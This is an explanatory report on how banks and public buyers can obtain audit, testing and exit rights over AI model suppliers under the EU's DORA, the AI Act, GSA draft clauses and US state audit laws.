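The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It regulates these firms as customers by setting out what their contracts with technology suppliers must contain, and a firm answers to its supervisor if a contract falls short.

Article 30 requires some terms in every such contract, including that the supplier cooperate with the bank's supervisors and help after an incident for free or at a price fixed in advance. Stronger terms are compulsory only if the service supports a "critical or important function", which roughly means one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with its licence. The same model, used through the same API, probably supports such a function if it decides which payments to block as fraud, but probably doesn't if it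 only answers questions about fees in a chatbot.

| Subject | What the contract must contain for a critical or important function |
|---|---|
| Audit | Unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit for the bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor |
| Performance | Precise targets, so that the bank can get faults corrected quickly |
| Notice | Warning of anything that might materially affect the service |
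| Security tests | The supplier's participation in tests that imitate real attackers |
| Exit | An adequate transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running |

DORA's audit right goes well beyond standard API terms. No other contract or policy may limit its effective use, so the narrow audit right in OpenAI's data addendum would hardly satisfy DORA for the fraud model. A European Commission technical standard lets banks use certificates and suppliers' own audit reports, but banks may not rely on these alone indefinitely.

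Suppliers get some protection. The bank must decide in advance, based on risk, how often to audit and what to examine. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the bank and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance. Still, someone who submitted a question to EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, called the phrase "unrestricted rights of access" "very troublesome" because it seemed to conflict with a law on communications services.

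DORA doesn't specify whether the audit right covers a model's behaviour. Article 30 treats audits as part of monitoring the supplier's performance, so the bank could argue that it may audit a fraud model for blocking the wrong payments. The developer could reply that DORA concerns the security and availability of technology, and that the model was online throughout. The bank can avoid this dispute by adding an error rate to the performance targets, because accuracy is then clearly part of the performance it may audit.

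Under Article 28, the bank must be able to end the contract after a significant breach, or if its monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter the supplier's performance, including material changes. A model update could count as a material change. The bank must also be able to leave if the supplier shows weaknesses in its risk management or if the arrangement prevents supervisors from doing their work.

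For critical functions, the bank must also document, test and review an exit plan. The plan must identify alternatives and cover a decline in quality as well as a complete failure. A second model that has already been tested is therefore much closer to being legally required for the bank's fraud checks than for its chatbot.

### If the supplier refuses

DORA has no express rule for when a supplier refuses the required terms. But a bank must check before signing that it meets the supervisory conditions for the contract, and it remains fully responsible for complying with the law. It therefore can't lawfully use the supplier for a critical function without the audit right. It can use the model for a less important function, buy it from a reseller that accepts the terms, or choose another model. If it has already signed, it has to renegotiate or carry out its exit plan.

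Buying from a reseller may not solve the problem. When the bank buys from the software firm, the developer becomes the firm's subcontractor, and a separate EU standard on subcontracting requires the bank's audit rights to extend to subcontractors that support critical functions. Supply chains rarely pass these rights down without such a requirement. This could make it hard for a small firm to sell to the bank, because the bank can't sign without the rights and the developer may see no reason to grant them for one small customer.

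The law still improves the bank's bargaining position, as similar rules did in the cloud negotiations that Hon, Millard and Walden studied. A developer that refuses the terms loses this kind of business from every European bank.

### The addenda that suppliers offer

Many cloud and software companies responded to DORA with a standard addendum, which saves them from negotiating with each bank separately. Microsoft offers one to eligible financial firms, alongside an older financial-services agreement. It also publishes a document that links its contract terms to Article 30 of DORA. The addendum gives customers an additional right to terminate if they disagree with a material change involving an "Important Provider", Microsoft's term for a material subcontractor.

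OpenAI's data addendum gives customers a narrower right of this kind. A customer can object within 30 days to a new subcontractor that will process its personal data. If the customer and OpenAI can't resolve the objection in another 30 days, either may end the affected services, and OpenAI refunds the unused prepaid fees. The right would not help a bank whose objection was unrelated to personal data, such as a concern about the subcontractor's effect on the model's reliability.

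Salesforce provides a financial-services addendum on request. The automation company Zapier incorporates its *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) Addendum* (2025) into its standard terms, so customers don't need to sign it separately. DigitalOcean (2025), a cloud company, began signing DORA addenda with eligible customers in April 2025 and hired the audit firm Schellman to examine its systems.

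Some AI companies also have addenda, but their contents vary. The *DORA Addendum* from DeepL, which develops translation models, covers termination and cooperation but leaves audit rights to the company's data protection agreement. A bank would need to check whether those rights cover more than data handling.

CodeRabbit sells an AI tool for reviewing code. Its *DORA Addendum* states that the service supports only software development and so doesn't directly support any critical function. That may be true for most customers, but a bank has to classify its own functions, and it might use the tool to check the code that runs its payments. If the bank's supervisor considered that use critical, the contract would still need the stronger terms, despite the statement in the addendum. CodeRabbit also treats resale to a financial firm as subcontracting and does not let its customer assign rights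 under the addendum without permission.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish a DORA addendum. They may offer one privately to banks, so a bank should ask before accepting the standard terms. It could also buy their models through a cloud platform that has an addendum, but should check that the addendum covers the model as well as the platform, since the developer's own terms may still apply.

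### Direct supervision of suppliers

DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisors, the European Supervisory Authorities, directly oversee a supplier if the financial sector depends on it heavily enough. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they identified the first such suppliers from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, then assessed how important each supplier was and how easily its customers could replace it.

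EU financial supervisors named 19 companies for joint oversight in November 2025, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. As of 2 December 2026, the list had no specialist AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future, but he gave no timetable. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected the supervisors to add one "sooner rather than later".

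A developer can itself apply for designation under DORA, and the supervisors then have six months to decide. They also count indirect reliance, so banks that use OpenAI's models through Azure could help OpenAI meet the criteria. Once designated, a company from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months if financial firms are to keep using it. OpenAI already signs its data addendum with most European customers through an Irish company.

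Designation would let the supervisors examine a developer's governance and risk management more thoroughly than any single bank could. It would not give the bank a copy of their findings or a legal claim if the model gave a wrong answer, and it doesn't prevent failures. CNA reports that a Google Cloud outage affected several European financial firms for hours in October 2026 and that a Microsoft outage in November lasted 24 hours.

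The European Supervisory Authorities' *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (July 2026) calls DORA and the EU's AI Act a "solid foundation" for dealing with highly capable models. The supervisors were worried mainly about attackers who use AI to find and exploit software flaws faster. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* notes that the statement puts no new legal duties on AI suppliers, but says it is likely to influence the questions and contract terms they get from banks. A bank may therefore find it easier to get a developer to discuss defences against hackers than a model's error rate on fee questions.

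### Sharing an audit

Individual audits are expensive for both the customer and the supplier. In a pooled audit, several customers examine a supplier together and share the cost and the findings. The best-known example is the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, made up of European banks, insurers and other financial firms. Deutsche Börse, the German stock-exchange company, helped start it in 2017. The group has audited large cloud companies, including Google Cloud, which it audited remotely in 2020 because of the pandemic.

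The members first choose a supplier and agree on the audit's scope, based on a published catalogue of cloud security controls. Auditors from the members' own staff read the supplier's documents, interview its employees and check samples of evidence that the controls work. The supplier can correct factual errors before the members receive the results. Each member then has to decide what the findings mean for its own use of the service, because a weakness in one region's data centres may matter to only some banks.

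The group doesn't publish its findings, so outsiders can't tell how many faults it has found or whether the suppliers fixed them. The audits show that large cloud companies will open their records to a group of customers. They are much weaker evidence that a developer would let such a group examine a model, since a catalogue of cloud controls doesn't test whether a model's answers are right.

The savings can be large. Suppose that an audit of a developer costs $2 million and 200 customers share it equally:

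$2,000,000 / 200 = $10,000 each.

If each of the 200 customers instead hired its own auditor for a smaller audit at $200,000, they would spend $40 million altogether. The pooled audit would also save the developer time. At 100 staff hours each, 200 separate audits would take 20,000 hours. The pooled audit would take 1,000, even if it required ten times as much of the developer's work as a separate one.

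Free riding could undermine the arrangement. If the audit leads the developer to fix a fault, customers who paid nothing also get the improved model. Suppose the audit is worth $15,000 to each of the 200 customers. All of them gain by paying $10,000, but if 67 drop out, the other 133 have to pay $15,038 each, which is more than the audit is worth to them. The group can discourage free riding by withholding the report from customers who didn't pay. This works better with banks than with most customers, because a bank may need the report to show its supervisor that it has audited a critical supplier.

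The scope of a shared audit is harder to agree on. Two hundred customers may agree to test the developer's access controls, but only twelve, all banks, may care how well the model answers banking questions in Spanish. If the group drops every subject that lacks majority support, each member gets a cheap audit that omits what it most wanted to know. Members could instead pay $8,000 each for a $1.6 million common audit and pay extra for any subjects they add. A $60,000 test of Spanish banking questions would then cost each of the twelve banks another $5,000.

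Auditing a model also requires the right skills. For technically complex services, DORA requires a bank to check that the auditors have these skills, whether it uses its own auditors or a pool. An expert in data-centre security may know little about measuring a model's refusal rate. A pool can more easily afford a specialist than one bank can.

OpenAI treats audit results as its own confidential information, so a group of its customers would want it to agree to a single audit and a shared report before they paid anyone. Ordinary accuracy tests require less cooperation from OpenAI. The customers could pool their test questions and have an independent tester run them through the public API. The tester should keep most of the questions secret, because 200 members would struggle to do so.

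DORA also provides for pooled security tests. At least every three years, large financial firms selected by their supervisors must run threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems. If such a test could harm the supplier's other customers, the supplier may agree in writing to hire an outside tester for several financial firms at once, with one of those firms directing the test. This would suit a model API well because many customers share its servers, but the directing firm needs real control if the supplier is paying the tester.

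### What public buyers have written down

Public buyers can propose their own terms to suppliers before negotiations begin. In the EU, a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission has published model clauses for buying AI, based partly on terms that the city of Amsterdam developed. The first version came out in 2023 and an updated one in March 2025, with a full set for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. In the US, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for federal agencies, published a draft AI clause in March 2026.

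| | EU model clauses, 2025 version | GSA draft, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | The buyer can have the supplier's compliance audited | Mostly duties to disclose the AI systems used and report incidents |
| Testing | The supplier tests the system against suitable measures and thresholds | The government can test the model itself, including for ideological bias |
| Use | The parties describe the intended purpose | Any lawful government purpose |
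| Exit | Handover of data sets; the main contract covers termination | Deletion of government data; the supplier may pay to replace a system that breaches the bias rules |
| Status | Voluntary, and not an official Commission position | A proposal that GSA put out for comment |

The EU clauses let the buyer see more of how the supplier built and tested the system. They follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so they cover risk management, documentation, logs and human oversight. A public body attaches them to its main contract, which must still cover payment, liability and other commercial terms. If the auditor finds that the system makes too many mistakes, the clauses require correction, but any damages depend on the main contract.

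The clauses suit custom systems better than frontier models accessed through an API. A software firm selling a product built on such a model can document its own filters, but it can't hand over training records that the model's developer won't provide. A town buying a chatbot to answer questions about parking permits may get either incomplete documentation or no bids. The town could limit the clauses to what the firm controls and ask for the developer's standard documentation for the rest. Nobody seems to have published a count of the contracts that use the clauses, so their effect on suppliers is hard to judge.

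The GSA draft focuses more on what the government may do with the model. It would stop suppliers from training on government data and from refusing requests under their own discretionary policies, a demand similar to the one behind Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense. Its testing right is still useful, because an agency that can measure bias through its own queries can also measure accuracy, unless the final wording limits testing to particular subjects.

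The draft would also make the company that signs the contract responsible for the developer whose model it supplies. The government could then hold that company to account, but a reseller can't retrain a model or change its filters. Suppliers objected to the proposal, and GSA extended the comment period. The draft binds nobody until it becomes part of a signed contract. Private customers would benefit only indirectly, if developers built testing tools for the government and then offered them to everyone.

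### Duties on developers in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts duties directly on model developers. Article 53 has applied to newly released general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching it since August 2026. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model and, on request, give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office or to national authorities. They must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.

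The software firm in the example is one of those companies, but the bank usually isn't. The firm is entitled to a description of the model's intended tasks, design and training data, among other things, but not to the full test results that the AI Office can request. The developer can also protect its trade secrets. If the developer provides too little, the firm can complain to the AI Office, but the Act doesn't give it a right to an audit or a refund. A contract could fill part of the gap by letting the firm pass the documentation to the bank and by making seriously wrong documentation a breach.

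Article 25(4) is closer to an audit right. It requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. The bank's fee chatbot would not count as high-risk, but a system that assesses people's creditworthiness normally does, so the maker of one built on a frontier model would need such an agreement with the model's developer.

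The EU has delayed the high-risk rules, which will apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Article 25(4) leaves the details to the parties, so the maker can enforce only what the contract promises. The maker would want the contract to name the snapshot, the test results and the number of test requests. It is unclear what the maker could do if the developer refused to support credit scoring.

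Developers can follow the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, but Meta declined. For models with the most serious risks, the code calls for independent outside evaluators unless, for example, the developer can't find a qualified one. The developer reports to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

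Charnock and colleagues explain that the "appropriate" access the Code requires can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, which leaves a lot of room for argument. They also note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A customer can't demand that the developer give evaluators more time, because the Code creates no contract with customers.

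### American audit laws and promises

Illinois has gone further than other states. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The act also sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. Developers must publish a report before deploying a new or modified frontier model, which could help customers learn what an update changed. The Transparency Coalition campaigns for such laws and commented on this one's wording, so it is not a neutral judge of how well they will work.

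California has focused on the auditors. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. If the software firm appoints a consultant to audit a model in California, it may therefore need to check that the consultant is registered, depending on how the state defines an audit. Virginia has only asked a commission to recommend a licensing system, and its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

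New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state but, unlike the Illinois law, doesn't require an annual outside audit. The state enforces the act, and customers can't sue under it.

The legal definition of an incident may also exclude a customer's problem. California's earlier law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack on Hugging Face didn't trigger this duty, because the law defines such incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. A misquoted bank fee would also fall outside that definition.

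Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and customers can't enforce it. A customer could still ask a signatory to repeat the auditor promise in its contract and specify who receives the auditor's report. The company may find it awkward to refuse because it has already made the promise publicly.

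| Rule | Who examines the developer | Who gets the results | What a customer can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | AI Office | AI Office; product makers get documentation | Product makers can complain to the AI Office |
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Whoever the agreement names | The maker of the high-risk system | The maker can enforce the agreement |
| Code of Practice | Outside evaluators | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Nothing |
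| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year | The public, as far as the law requires publication | No evident right |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registered auditors | Depends on the audit | No evident right |
| New York RAISE Act | State officials | The state; the public gets safety plans | Nothing |
| White House accord | An external auditor | Unclear | Nothing |
| Proposed FRONTIER Act | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Nothing unless Congress passes it |

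### Cost, duplication and paper compliance

Developers can object that this scrutiny costs too much, since they need staff to answer questions and protect secrets from the auditors. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation, and they expect common standards to reduce the time spent negotiating terms. Cost is a weak objection for a developer with Anthropic's revenue. But a $2 million audit could ruin a small company that sells a product built on a model, which is a good reason to limit mandatory audits to frontier developers and let smaller suppliers share audits.

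Duplication is a more serious problem. A developer might have to give the same access logs to its annual auditor in Illinois, evaluators under the Code of Practice, an auditor under the White House accord and inspectors from dozens of banks. DORA offers a partial model. When a bank completes a threat-led penetration test, its authority issues a certificate so that authorities in other EU countries can recognise the result. Illinois and the EU have no similar arrangement with each other. Their authorities could at least accept the same evidence for facts that don't depend on local law, such as which employees can copy a model's weights.

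Some duplication is useful because two auditors may find different faults. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators with deep access with a larger number of outside auditors who are more independent but see less. The embedded evaluators might notice a problem in the training records, and the outside auditors might be more willing to publish it. A single audit that satisfied everyone would be cheaper, but any mistake in it would mislead every regulator and customer.

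The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors with accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they approve a company's accounts, and cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. But Andersen approved Enron's accounts despite that risk, so the example also shows that concern for reputation doesn't always prevent bad audits.

Companies may also comply with audit requirements in name only. New York City has required audits of certain automated hiring tools since 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the required notices for job applicants. The others didn't necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. That discretion makes the law very hard to enforce from outside.

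DORA gives banks similar discretion to decide which functions are critical, and a supplier's addendum can encourage them to classify a function as non-critical. Supervisors can challenge these decisions more easily than outsiders can, because they can demand a bank's register of technology contracts. They could pick a few AI services that banks have labelled as unimportant and ask what would happen if each gave wrong answers for a week.
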